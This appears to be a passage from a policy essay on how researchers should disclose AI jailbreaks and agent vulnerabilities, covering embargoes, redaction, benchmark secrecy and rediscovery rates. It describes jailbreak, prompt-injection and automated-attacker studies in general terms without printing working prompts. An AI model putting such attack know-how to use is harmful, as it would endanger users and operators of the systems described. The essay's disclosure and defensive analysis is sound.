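A finder can set an embargo without a coordinator. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 33 vulnerabilities in systems from Coral, Fetch.AI and Google that let AI agents buy things for their users. Most were flaws in the ordinary software around the AI models, so developers could patch them. Louck notified all three security teams on 6 July 2026 and set the embargo to end 90 days later, on 4 October.

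By 27 July, the date of the paper, Google's reward programme for open-source software had declined the reports about its payment protocol, and Louck had filed separate security advisories. Coral and Fetch.AI had not yet responded substantively. A newer version of Coral's software fixed one of the eleven reported flaws, although three weeks is too short a time to blame the company for leaving the other ten.

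Louck published the paper in July, with 69 days of the embargo left. It named the affected products, described the types of weakness and included a defence that operators could install straight away without changing the platforms. Louck withheld the details most useful to an attacker, the working attack code and the exact locations of the flaws, until October.

The public description could help a skilled attacker rediscover the flaws before October, and Louck planned to go ahead with the release then whether or not the vendors had patches. But Google had already rejected the reports, and keeping every detail secret would have protected its users only if someone at Google was still working on a fix.

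Some jailbreaks can't be divided so neatly, but the example's disclosure schedule is still useful. Every vendor was notified on the same day, knew when the details would be published, and couldn't extend the embargo by failing to reply.

### Is coordinating first worth it?

The main benefit of coordination is that the developer can act before more attackers learn the technique. Suppose a developer needs two weeks to block a jailbreak, and publishing it would cause 50 additional misuses a week before then and one a week afterwards. Delaying publication for those two weeks would prevent 100 misuses, while waiting for the rest of a 45-day embargo would prevent only about four more. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why an embargo can be much more valuable before the fix than after it.

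If the developer has no fix, publication would cause 50 additional misuses in the first week, and the same number in the tenth or the fiftieth. Waiting another week therefore always looks worthwhile, and a researcher who considers only these harms will never publish. A fixed publication date prevents indefinite delay, but it also means accepting harm on that date in return for other benefits, such as warning other developers and pressing the company to find a better defence.

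Coordination also lets finders get credit without publishing first. CERT/CC names the reporter unless they prefer otherwise, and bounties can pay them. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Others who feel ignored may publish to get attention or to force a quick fix. CERT/CC justifies its deadline on similar grounds, saying that without a responsible route to disclosure, finders often feel they have no choice but to go public.

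The strongest practical objection is that developers control too much of the process. Gleave has contacts at many AI companies, and he and Barton-Cooper report that those companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee any action. Legal risk may make this worse. Scholars have warned that when a company documents a danger, it creates evidence for people who later sue it for negligence. A company worried about this has a reason not to acknowledge a report, although ignoring one could also look bad in court.

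An embargo also can't stop attackers who find the vulnerability themselves. Syed and Khan describe a case from October 2026 in which Amazon's cloud division saw attempts to exploit flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, before the flaws were made public. It was unclear whether any attempt had succeeded on a real system. CERT/CC and VulnCheck shorten their embargoes when they see exploitation, but the finder of a jailbreak usually can't see it, because the evidence is in the developer's logs and the developer decides whether to share it.

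These objections apply mainly to open-ended coordination. A private report with a publication date is only a small burden on the finder at the start, and even a company that excludes jailbreaks from its bounty may block a serious one after reading about it. But if the company replies that it won't do anything, there is no reason to give it more time. VulnCheck's policy lets the timeline lapse when a vendor says it won't fix a problem. For a dangerous jailbreak, the finder should then quickly warn other developers and the relevant authorities, and decide separately how much of the finding to make public.

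## Immediate, partial and delayed publication

A researcher who has told the developers about a jailbreak still has to decide how much detail to publish, who may see the rest, and when. These decisions can vary for each part of the finding. For example, the researcher could send the full prompts to the developers today, publish a one-paragraph description next month, and never release the prompts to the public. Failure-First argues that existing disclosure frameworks mostly address when to publish, while the D-Score addresses how much. Both questions matter for jailbreaks, but neither covers who gets access to the details that stay private.

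### Immediate full publication

For years, researchers who attacked machine learning systems published everything immediately. Spring and colleagues called this a "zero notification paradigm", because results tended to appear without warning to the algorithm's developers or users. They cite a tracker that had listed more than 1,900 papers in the field since 2014.

The habit of publishing openly made some sense, because there was often nobody to notify. CERT/CC once published a note on gradient descent, a standard procedure for training neural networks, because classifiers trained that way are vulnerable to manipulated inputs. Nobody owns gradient descent or keeps a list of the products that rely on it. But open publication hadn't informed the right people either. Researchers had known about the problem for years, while engineers and policy specialists complained that news of such flaws wasn't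 reaching those who needed it.

Full publication lets other people check a claim, which matters because jailbreaks are easy to exaggerate. A model may stop refusing and still give a useless answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cites an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT, for the criticism that simple success rates can therefore overstate an attack. Readers who see only a percentage, without the prompts and answers, must trust the author's scoring.

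Published attacks also help people who build defences. Spring and colleagues observed that researchers had quickly shown most guidance on defending machine learning to be inadequate. This is hard to show without attacks to test the guidance against. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, requires anyone who submits results to release the attack prompts.

Publication can pressure a developer that has ignored a private report. According to an AI Frontiers article, many people who find jailbreaks post them on X rather than accept an indefinite non-disclosure agreement. The article cites an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning to vendors that make legal threats or break their commitments.

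The main objection to publishing a jailbreak immediately is that attackers can use it to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. A fast response helps less here than in software, where an attacker who arrives after a company patches its servers gets nothing. If a model tells an attacker on Monday how to make a weapon and the developer blocks the prompt on Wednesday, the attacker still has the instructions. A fast response may help more against jailbreaks used for cyberattacks, since an attacker who needs the model throughout a long operation loses its help when the developer blocks the jailbreak.

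Lohn and Hoffman's argument that exploits are too brittle to be much of a threat is no longer very reassuring. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Their prompts may not have come from published research, but the reports show that some readers would use prompts that were published.

Pressure also achieves little when the developer can't fix the model already in use. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall or update the copies. The developer can make the next version safer, but attackers can keep using the old one.

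Immediate full publication is a good choice for findings that give attackers nothing new, such as evidence that a common filter misses jailbreaks. For a new universal jailbreak in a capable model, researchers can get most of the same benefits by showing the details to fewer people.

### Redaction in practice

In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) catalogued 41 patterns of weakness in language models and tested most of them, mainly on commercial models. He sent the affected providers prompts, responses and descriptions of the mechanisms so they could reproduce the problems and work on them. He then divided his material into two sets.

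The public set contains the test protocol, sanitised prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on the redactions. The restricted set contains the full transcripts. Schwarz shares it with affected providers, who need it to fix and retest their models, and with peer reviewers and editors, who need it to check his results. Nobody else has automatic access, and he does not authorise recipients to redistribute it.

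Some of the models had produced something close to working malicious code. Schwarz substituted placeholders for the most dangerous specifics, such as system calls, file paths and credential locations, but left the sequence of steps intact to document what the model had done. Without that sequence, readers couldn't tell a concrete plan from vague talk. Placeholders offer less protection against a competent programmer, who may be able to fill some of them in.

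In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used an automated attacker to test three leading models in 15 conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. He published the evaluation code, conversation logs, scores and the reasoning of the AI judges, but withheld the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks. Researchers who want to replicate the study can ask him for the full material.

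Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any vendor because he had found no new technical vulnerability. The successful prompts used general approaches that other papers had already described. He withheld their exact wording because it might help attackers without helping researchers much.

It makes sense to publish a category of attack that everyone knows about, but less sense not to tell the developers that it still works. Three of the four jailbreaks succeeded on the first attempt, with the highest possible score from all three judges, and the companies may not have known that those prompts worked on their models. If the wording was useful enough to attackers to justify withholding it, it was probably also useful to the engineers who had to block it, and emailing the three companies would have taken very little effort.

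His redaction also has a larger gap. The paper lists the model that wrote the attack prompts among its public releases, so anyone who can run that model can generate new prompts without the originals. The hardware is too expensive for most casual users, but not for a well-funded group. Researchers who withhold prompts should also consider whether they are releasing a tool that produces similar ones.

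### Publishing benchmark results

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from the MLCommons consortium, explains that a benchmark makes public claims comparing many systems, while an ordinary vulnerability report concerns one defect. A vague public notice about a defect can still be useful if the vendor has the details. A claim that one company's model resists jailbreaks better than another's is useful only if buyers and regulators can trust it, so they need to know how the testers reached it.

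Publishing a benchmark's prompts can make its scores unreliable. Developers may train their models on the prompts, perhaps by accident, since training data includes so much of the internet. The models then score well because they have memorised the test. MLCommons (2026) cites BenchRisk, a framework for judging the quality of benchmarks, which gave 26 AI benchmarks a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. Benchmark creators therefore have a reason to keep even prompts that would be useless to an attacker private.

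MLCommons publishes how its scoring works, including the rubric, the rules for what counts as a violation and the measured error rates. It withholds the identity of the AI models that judge the answers, their instructions and the thresholds it applies, because developers could otherwise tune their models to score well with these judges. It stores the complete evidence and gives authorised auditors and researchers controlled access to it.

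In normal coordinated disclosure, developers get the full details before anyone else. Under the MLCommons approach, affected organisations can get more evidence than the public, but the test prompts stay protected. Developers should learn in general terms how their models failed, because if they had the exact prompts, they could block those without fixing the underlying weakness. Withholding the prompts is sensible for a test that MLCommons wants to reuse, but it would be a poor way to report a dangerous new jailbreak, which the developer needs to reproduce quickly.

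MLCommons now reveals more about individual systems than it used to. It removed the systems' identities from the results of its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. Version 1.0 gives an overall grade for each of eight systems and shows how much less safe each one became under attack. Across all eight, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent for ordinary harmful requests to 18.65 percent for jailbreaks.

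MLCommons does not yet publish how each system performed on each type of hazard, partly because the figures aren't accurate enough. A member organisation suggested releasing such sensitive results only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed. It couldn't meet that condition this time because its automated judges made too many mistakes and it had only 24 original prompts per hazard.

Suppose a system gives unsafe answers to 5 of 24 prompts, or 21 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is roughly 16 percentage points, even if the judges make no mistakes. If a second system fails on 8 prompts, the difference is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. A company could lose customers over a ranking that would reverse with a different set of prompts.

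For weapons capable of mass harm, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all systems. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for each system later, because child-safety experts said these results would help organisations that respond to such abuse. It scrutinised both hazards equally but reached different conclusions because the likely readers could use the results in different ways.

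Comparative results can help attackers even when no prompts are published. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Attackers can learn from the ranking which model to try first. But a determined attacker can also learn this by testing all four models, while most buyers and officials can't, so defenders probably gain more from the ranking.

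The table shows how these projects divided their material, along with Louck's study of AI shopping agents.

| Project | Public | Restricted | Who can get the restricted material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Protocol, sanitised prompts, scoring rules, summary results | Full transcripts | Affected providers, peer reviewers and editors |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Code, logs, scores, attacker model | Attack prompts, two task descriptions | Researchers who ask him |
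| MLCommons | Overall grades, pooled results, scoring rules, error rates | Attacks, prompts, responses, judging set-up | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers |
| Louck | Product names, types of weakness, a defence | Attack code, exact locations of flaws | Vendors first, then everyone after 90 days |

### Rebuilding an attack from its description

Partial publication works only if readers can't fill in the missing details, but experts often can, as with Failure-First's cross-vendor jailbreak. MLCommons conceals which attacks it used, but it took all of them from existing research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. It also publishes a classification of jailbreaks into 17 mechanisms. An expert could probably use this information to assemble a similar test, though not to recover the exact one.

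Redaction still has some value because it stops people who could copy a prompt but not write one. They greatly outnumber the experts, who may not need the paper anyway. Readers who are good at prompting but haven't had the relevant idea are a harder case. A one-sentence description may give them nearly everything they need if the jailbreak depends on a surprising idea that is easy to put into words, but it gives them very little if the idea is obvious and the wording took weeks of trial and error.

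MLCommons asks whether published information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. Researchers could test this before publication by giving the redacted draft to a skilled colleague who hasn't seen the prompts, and telling another colleague only that the model has a jailbreak. If the first needs 5 hours to rebuild the jailbreak and the second needs 40, the draft contains most of the attack and the researchers should cut it further. If they need 35 and 40 hours, the draft is fairly safe.

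Comparing two people is a crude test, but it may be better than the author's guess, because people who know the answer find it hard to judge how much a hint reveals. Schwarz, Owiredu-Ashley and MLCommons don't mention any such test in their disclosure statements.

### Waiting for a defence

Failure-First calls fixed deadlines "structurally inappropriate" for weaknesses that have no tested defence. A deadline gives a vendor time to build a patch, but if no patch is possible, it passes without making anyone safer. Failure-First would instead tie release to the development of a defence.

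Suppose researchers have a 5 percent chance each month of producing a workable defence. There is then an 86 percent chance that a 90-day deadline will expire before they have one. But if the finder waits for a defence before publishing, there is a 54 percent chance that the finding will still be private after a year, and a 16 percent chance after three years. The 5 percent figure is invented, and some weaknesses may never have a complete defence.

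If publication must wait for an effective defence, someone has to decide whether a defence is good enough. If a new filter blocks 99 percent of attempts, the developer could call it effective to close the case, or partial to keep an embarrassing finding private. The rule also rewards inaction, since a developer can prevent publication by never working on a defence. A fixed publication date avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the developer's progress.

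Another odd consequence of Failure-First's rule is that it delays only the least dangerous part of the finding, because researchers can never publish the prompts in the coordinated band. The rule also assumes that defenders can't use a warning without a defence, which is often wrong. Spring and colleagues point out that organisations that learn of an unfixable weakness can reconsider whether they need the system or add protections around it. For instance, a company could stop an AI agent from changing its production systems until the developer finds a better solution.

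Failure-First doesn't seem to follow the rule consistently. It has published its general finding about ordinary instructions to robots, although it says no defence is known. Its public disclosure policy also promises to follow standard coordinated disclosure timelines, which normally set calendar deadlines.

The wait under the D-Score isn't completely open-ended. Failure-First tells researchers to reassess a finding if a defence appears, if another group publishes something equivalent, or if vulnerable systems become more or less common. They should also review every finding that scores 7 or more after 12 months. If an attack using that type of vulnerability causes an incident, they should treat the finding as one tier less restricted, because the incident creates an obligation to disclose. These triggers are useful, but only an incident strongly favours publication, and researchers can decide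 at a 12-month review to keep waiting.

Delay is also less valuable if someone else will soon find the same weakness. In a mailing-list discussion published by Openwall (2026), a contributor was tempted to treat any software flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others", and to give up on embargoes for them. The discussion also raised the possibility that AI companies train on their users' conversations, which could, after an unknown time, make a flaw easier for later users to find. This concern is a good reason not to assume that a private finding will stay private for years, though it is not evidence that leaks have happened.

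A better schedule would give each part of the finding its own release condition. Much as AI Frontiers proposes for non-disclosure agreements, the finder could publish a general account on a fixed date, as long as it doesn't reveal the method. The finder could withhold the prompts until there is a tested defence. The developer would still face public pressure, and an attacker would get much less from the general account than from the full prompts.

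### The cost to replication and outsiders

Owiredu-Ashley's study shows why other researchers may need the details. Four jailbreaks in 15 conversations is a rate of 27 percent, but if the conversations are treated as independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 52 percent. He stresses that the sample is too small for general conclusions. A better estimate would require many more conversations under the same conditions. Researchers can use his public code, but they need his permission to see the original prompts, so access depends on him continuing to answer emailed requests.

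Delayed publication can make replication impossible. Schwarz ran his tests between 20 August and 10 September 2025, mostly on models that their developers could change or withdraw at any time. If a researcher releases prompts two years after testing, people outside the company may no longer be able to run them on the same model. Open-weight models don't have this problem, because reviewers can keep the original files. MLCommons tested only open-weight models, so an authorised reviewer could rerun its attacks much later.

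For hosted models, the saved transcripts may eventually be the only evidence, so other people need to know that nobody has altered them. Schwarz offers reviewers and affected providers a cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint of the restricted archive that no longer matches if anyone changes a single character. Auditors can use it to confirm that they have the same data as everyone else. Researchers could publish the fingerprint with the paper, since it would reveal practically nothing about the prompts. It would show that nobody had changed the transcripts since the fingerprint was made, but not that they were genuine to begin with.

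Peer reviewers who receive full transcripts can check whether the author scored the answers fairly, but they may not have the time or permission to rerun the attacks. So far, an MLCommons member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, but a review by an organisation with no ties to MLCommons would be more convincing.

Restricted access tends to favour people who already have connections. Owiredu-Ashley offers summaries of his two hidden tasks to "verified AI safety researchers", but doesn't explain how he verifies them. A student with a good idea for a defence may have no affiliation to show him, and a small company may not know whom to ask.

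A similar problem is emerging in ordinary software security. OpenUK describes Athena, a coalition that the security company Chainguard launched in June 2026 with members such as Cisco and JPMorganChase. Members report flaws in open source software to Athena before public disclosure, and choose who sees them and how long the embargo lasts. Athena publishes some data about the flaws, and members get patched versions of the software through Chainguard. OpenUK worries that the security of free software will increasingly depend on paid subscriptions and membership schemes.

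AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) argues that evaluators should release results for every test item in as much detail as possible. This argument is strong for tests of ordinary abilities, where the main risk is that models will memorise the answers, but weaker for working jailbreaks, which can hurt people.

Evaluators can publish the results for each prompt without publishing the prompts. They could give each prompt a number, state its general category, and list every model's score and every judge's rating. Outsiders could then recalculate the averages, check the margins of error and find prompts on which the judges disagreed. But outsiders couldn't tell whether a prompt was a fair test, so a few trusted reviewers would still need to see the text. To publish these results, MLCommons would have to relax its current rule against publishing each system's results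 by hazard. It plans to do so for some hazards once the results are accurate enough.

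## When withholding is justified

Failure-First reserves withholding for findings that are very detailed, easy to reproduce, effective against many systems and hard to defend against. Such a finding has D-Score ratings of 3 for specificity and reproducibility, and at least 2 for target scope and defence availability.

These conditions are stricter than the score band meant to apply them. Fifteen score profiles total 10 or more, but only four of them meet every condition. A jailbreak with a partial mitigation can reach 10 (3, 3, 3, 1), and so can one that works on a single model version (3, 3, 1, 3). Both fall in the withholding band even though one of the main reasons for withholding is weak. Researchers should therefore check each condition separately before withholding a finding, and also assess how much harm it could do, which the D-Score doesn't rate.

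### What to withhold, and from whom

A researcher who finds a jailbreak decides what to withhold and, separately, from whom. They can keep just the prompts private or hide the jailbreak's existence too, and they can tell the developer but not the public, or tell nobody. A good reason to keep a working prompt off the internet doesn't justify hiding the problem from the developer, which could block it.

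In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave developers and the public different information. They tested AI models on real, unpatched software flaws that they had reported privately. They published the models' scores and disclosed that the flaws existed, but withheld the names of the programs, the attack instructions and the repairs. They also replaced the types of weakness with labels such as "Group 1". The private reports gave developers the information they needed, and the public paper revealed very little that attackers could use.

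Announcing that something exists, even without details, can encourage other people to recreate it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding the original was futile. Announcing a jailbreak without details is usually safe because attackers already assume that jailbreaks exist, but it would be riskier to announce a kind of attack that people had not thought possible.

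Failure-First gives inconsistent advice about notifying developers. The D-Score's instructions for the top band don't mention them, but under Failure-First's three-level scheme the most dangerous material goes to the affected developers and regulators. The three-level scheme is better on this point, because a universal jailbreak that scores 12 is what a developer most needs to know about.

Researchers who withhold a vulnerability from the public also have a legal reason to report it privately. Failure-First argues that people hurt by a published attack could blame the publication, while people hurt through an unpublished vulnerability could call the researchers negligent if they knew about it and told neither the company deploying the system nor a regulator. Failure-First considers this dilemma unavoidable, but a private report would probably remove most of the legal risk of silence without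 giving the public a working attack.

Withholding a finding from the developer is hard to justify unless the developer is likely to misuse it. Even the developer of an open-weight model can use the report to improve the next version.

### When publication helps attackers more

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. One example is a working prompt for getting weapons advice from a model, which would be harmless if it didn't work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a typology of such hazards in 2011.

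Publication improves security if it helps defenders more than attackers, and this balance matters more when the possible harm is greater. To assess it, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the information anyway and whether they could use it. They also ask whether defenders would have known already and whether publication would get more people working on a solution. Finally, they ask whether an effective solution is possible and how hard it would be to install everywhere.

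Publication most helps people who can use the information but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A new idea mainly helps skilled attackers, who can work out the rest, while ready-made code mainly helps unskilled ones. A researcher may therefore have to withhold the idea as well as the prompt to stop a skilled prompter.

People who favour publication often reply that dangerous groups will find the technique anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a state running a disinformation campaign may employ capable researchers, but argue that it is a mistake to consider only the most capable attackers. Failure-First makes a similar point about the argument that jailbreaks exist whether or not anyone documents them. It says this argument is convincing for well-resourced attackers, but less so for people who couldn't find and test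 a technique themselves. It adds that the available data can't show whether documenting jailbreaks helps these people more than it helps defenders.

The balance between the benefits and risks of publication differs between fields. Software companies can often patch a flaw within weeks, and the patch usually removes the flaw completely and can reach users automatically. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been much worse for security, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one.

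In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete solution was to give up master keys, which would have required owners around the world to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible for publishing the method, though publishing vulnerabilities was normal in his own field, computer security.

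A jailbreak of a hosted chat model is harder to fix than a typical software flaw but easier to fix than a flaw in a physical lock, because the developer can act centrally but may manage only a partial mitigation. A jailbreak of an open-weight model is more like a lock flaw, because each operator has to add protections separately.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They were writing mainly about research that gives people new abilities, such as imitating a voice on the telephone, rather than about flaws in a model's safeguards. Society can't easily "patch" the habit of recognising people by their voices, whereas a developer can often block a reported prompt. Their conclusion therefore applies best to jailbreaks that nobody can block. They also left out benefits other than security, such as scientific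 progress, so publishing research that worsens security could still be worthwhile overall.

### The comparison with biosecurity

Failure-First's main model for withholding is biology's review of dual-use research of concern, legitimate research whose results someone could use to do serious harm. It describes the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewing studies before publication if they fall into any of seven categories of experiment, including those that make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or able to infect new hosts. Even a scientifically valuable study may face restrictions if the danger of publishing it outweighs the benefit.

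Shevlane and Dafoe argue that if scientists can't develop a vaccine or treatment for a virus, publishing instructions for making it helps attackers and does little for anyone else. If scientists could develop a treatment reasonably quickly, publication might help them do so. Failure-First gives a higher risk score when no defence exists for much the same reason.

The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the developer of a hosted model can sometimes block a jailbreak for all its users within days, while nobody can immunize a whole population against a virus that quickly. A private report about a jailbreak can therefore do more good than one about a virus.

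Secrecy is also likely to last longer in biology. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that finding a software vulnerability is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Jailbreaks seem closer to software vulnerabilities in this respect, since the UK AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

Jailbreak prompts also differ from biology papers in how easily readers can use them, which makes the case for withholding prompts stronger. Someone who reads how to alter a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, while using a complete jailbreak prompt may require only an account with the chatbot. Turning the chatbot's answers into a weapon could still be very hard.

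The biggest problem with the comparison to biosecurity is that biosecurity reviewers start by assessing how dangerous a result is, which the D-Score leaves out. The comparison works well for jailbreaks that get useful help with weapons of mass harm, where the information would be dangerous from any source. For most other jailbreaks, the comparison is a poor reason to conceal that the problem exists.

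### Warning people who have no defence

The main disagreement about withholding is what to do when no defence exists. The D-Score adds 3 points towards silence, because attackers would gain knowledge that defenders can't counter. CSET draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares machine learning systems that vendors can't or won't patch to unsupported versions of Windows XP. Users of unsupported software need to pay more attention to its weaknesses because nobody will fix them.

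Shevlane and Dafoe are sceptical about telling users about vulnerabilities so that they can decide for themselves. Telling users doesn't empower them if it leaves them with a problem that has no good solution. For example, a public warning that AI can write convincing fake news may lead people to distrust true news as well.

Whether a warning helps depends on how many people can act on it, and on how much it helps attackers. Suppose that publishing a warning multiplies the number of attacks on each vulnerable system by k, and that a share a of operators respond by switching off the vulnerable feature. The total number of attacks is then k × (1 − a) times what it was before. The warning reduces attacks if

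a > 1 − 1/k

If a one-sentence warning increases attacks by 10 percent, it does more good than harm once about 9 percent of operators respond. The share needed rises to more than half if a detailed description doubles the attacks, and to more than 90 percent if a complete exploit multiplies them by ten. A response rate that high is unlikely. These calculations leave out the harm from losing the feature, but they show why a lack of defences can justify withholding the details while publishing a warning.

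They also show why the two sides disagree. If hostile text on a web page can take control of a company's AI agent, the company can remove the agent's permissions the same day, so *a* can be high. The potential victims of a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon have nothing to switch off, so *a* is close to zero and any increase in attacks makes them less safe. Publication would then be justified only by some other benefit, such as alerting developers whom the researcher couldn't contact.

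The D-Score doesn't distinguish between these two cases because it measures only whether someone can defend the system, not whether people can avoid using it. When a weakness has no defence but people can easily avoid using the system, the weakness's existence should be public.

### How long a secret lasts

Withholding protects people only while nobody else finds the vulnerability. The simplest way to model rediscovery is to assume that it happens at a constant rate r, so that the chance of it in any short period is r times the length of the period. The chance that nobody has found the vulnerability by time t is then exp(−rt), and the chance that somebody has is

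P(t) = 1 − exp(−rt)

At an illustrative rate of 5 percent a month, the chance is about 14 percent after three months, 45 percent after a year and 70 percent after two years.

The benefit of secrecy is also limited in the model, because the finding stays private for an average of 1/r, or 20 months at this rate. If publication would cause ten extra misuses a month, withholding the finding forever would prevent about 200 on average.

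Each further month of withholding is also worth less than the one before, because the vulnerability is more likely to be known already. Suppose publishing has other benefits, such as warning users, that are worth as much as preventing four misuses a month. Withholding is better at first, when it prevents ten misuses a month. After about 18 months it can be expected to prevent only four, and from then on the researcher should publish.

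This simple version probably underestimates the value of secrecy, because it treats one rediscovery as if everyone had learned the technique. The second finder may be another careful researcher who reports it privately. If only one rediscovery in five is by someone malicious, the chance of a malicious rediscovery is 1 percent a month, or about 11 percent within a year.

Researchers have measured rediscovery for ordinary software, though not for jailbreaks. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that at least two independent parties had reported 12.7 percent of them. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. The paper also cites a 2005 study of Microsoft's security bulletins that found a rate of just under 8 percent. Its best-known example is Heartbleed, a serious flaw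 in widely used encryption software that went unnoticed for three years until two groups found it within days of each other.

Other researchers have found much lower rates. Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* presents an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of 5.7 percent a year. That is about half a percent a month, a tenth of the illustrative rate, and would give a secret an even chance of lasting nearly 12 years. According to the slides, the choice of time interval can change the percentage significantly.

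The difference affects policy because the US government sometimes keeps software flaws secret so it can use them for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely choose to disclose them.

The assumption of a constant rate doesn't fit the evidence well. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of rediscoveries of Chrome and Android flaws came within a month of the first report. At a constant 5 percent a month, only about 11 percent of the first year's rediscoveries would come that early. Patches may explain some of the difference, since people stop reporting a flaw once the vendor has fixed it. But some flaws are probably also easy to find and others very hard.

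If some findings are much harder to rediscover than others, one that has stayed secret for a few months may be less likely to be rediscovered than a new one. For example, if half of all withheld findings were easy, with a rediscovery rate of 50 percent a month, and half were hard, with a rate of half a percent, about 82 percent of the findings still secret after three months would be hard ones. This is a reason to wait longer before publishing, but only if the researcher has some way of knowing that the finding is still secret.

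### Rediscovery with AI

The older figures come from a time when people did most of the searching for flaws. In the mailing-list discussion about flaws found with language models, Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote that independent groups using these models were reporting the same issue during the embargo, according to Openwall. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, replied that his team saw duplicates within a few days.

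The kernel developers have since changed their rules, and new documentation requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly. Tom's Hardware reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May 2026 because so many people were reporting the same bugs.

Parallel discovery can also end an embargo early. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag was meant to stay under embargo until 12 May 2026, but an unrelated third party broke the embargo on 7 May, before all the patches were ready.

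*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested rediscovery more directly. It used six software flaws linked to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding such flaws, which Anthropic did not release to the public. Three publicly available models each had three attempts per flaw, and people checked whether the answers identified the right one. GPT-5.5 found three of the six flaws, succeeding in 5 of 18 attempts at a total cost of about $61. Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none.

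Six flaws are too few to estimate a rate, and they were already public before the test. The experiment still suggests that withholding a powerful model doesn't keep all of its discoveries private, since anyone could find some of them with a cheaper model for about $12 per success.

It is unclear how quickly people rediscover jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. Withholding a jailbreak is therefore likely to achieve much less for a weakly protected model than for a well protected one.

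Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore the argument that another group will soon publish anyway, and to ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. Otherwise each group could use the others as its excuse, and all of them would publish something that none of them thought should be public. This rule is good when the other group is hypothetical, but it is less useful to a researcher who learns that two strangers have just reported the same jailbreak, because attackers may well have found it too.

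### Pressure to fix, and reputations

Withholding also makes it easier for developers to do nothing. Failure-First reports that two leading models resisted every older jailbreak it tried, while its cross-vendor jailbreak still worked on frontier models. This is consistent with developers training their models against attacks they know about. Private reports could have prompted the same training, but a published attack also reaches developers whom the finder didn't know about or couldn't contact.

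Failure-First raises the opposite concern, that publishing ways to detect some attacks will push attackers towards others that are harder to detect. It acknowledges that it has not seen attackers respond to its own publications this way. Even if they did, the remedy would probably be to withhold only the detection rules.

Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. When a developer says that the details are too dangerous to release, outsiders can't check whether it wants to protect the public or its share price. Shevlane and Dafoe mention accountability among the benefits of openness, because outsiders can't judge what laboratories are doing without some view of it.

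As with non-disclosure agreements, a company that withholds facts no attacker could use, such as the date of the report, should have to explain why. Researchers can also have selfish motives for withholding, since claiming to have found a jailbreak too dangerous for anyone to verify attracts attention. They should let at least one independent person see the evidence.

### What early private access achieves

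Withholding a finding from the public is more useful if defenders can use the extra time. Two studies from late 2026 are relevant, though neither is about jailbreaks.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied Project Glasswing. In this project, Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own and open source software. The study compared 13 of these companies with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded. The companies with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

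The effect on attacks is less clear. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of these firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but Mosk calls the decline suggestive because so few firms had access. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change relative to other large firms outside China. The share can fall without any attacks being prevented. For example, if a company discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the share is 1.4 percent, but it halves if the company then finds and discloses another 1,000 that no attacker was using.

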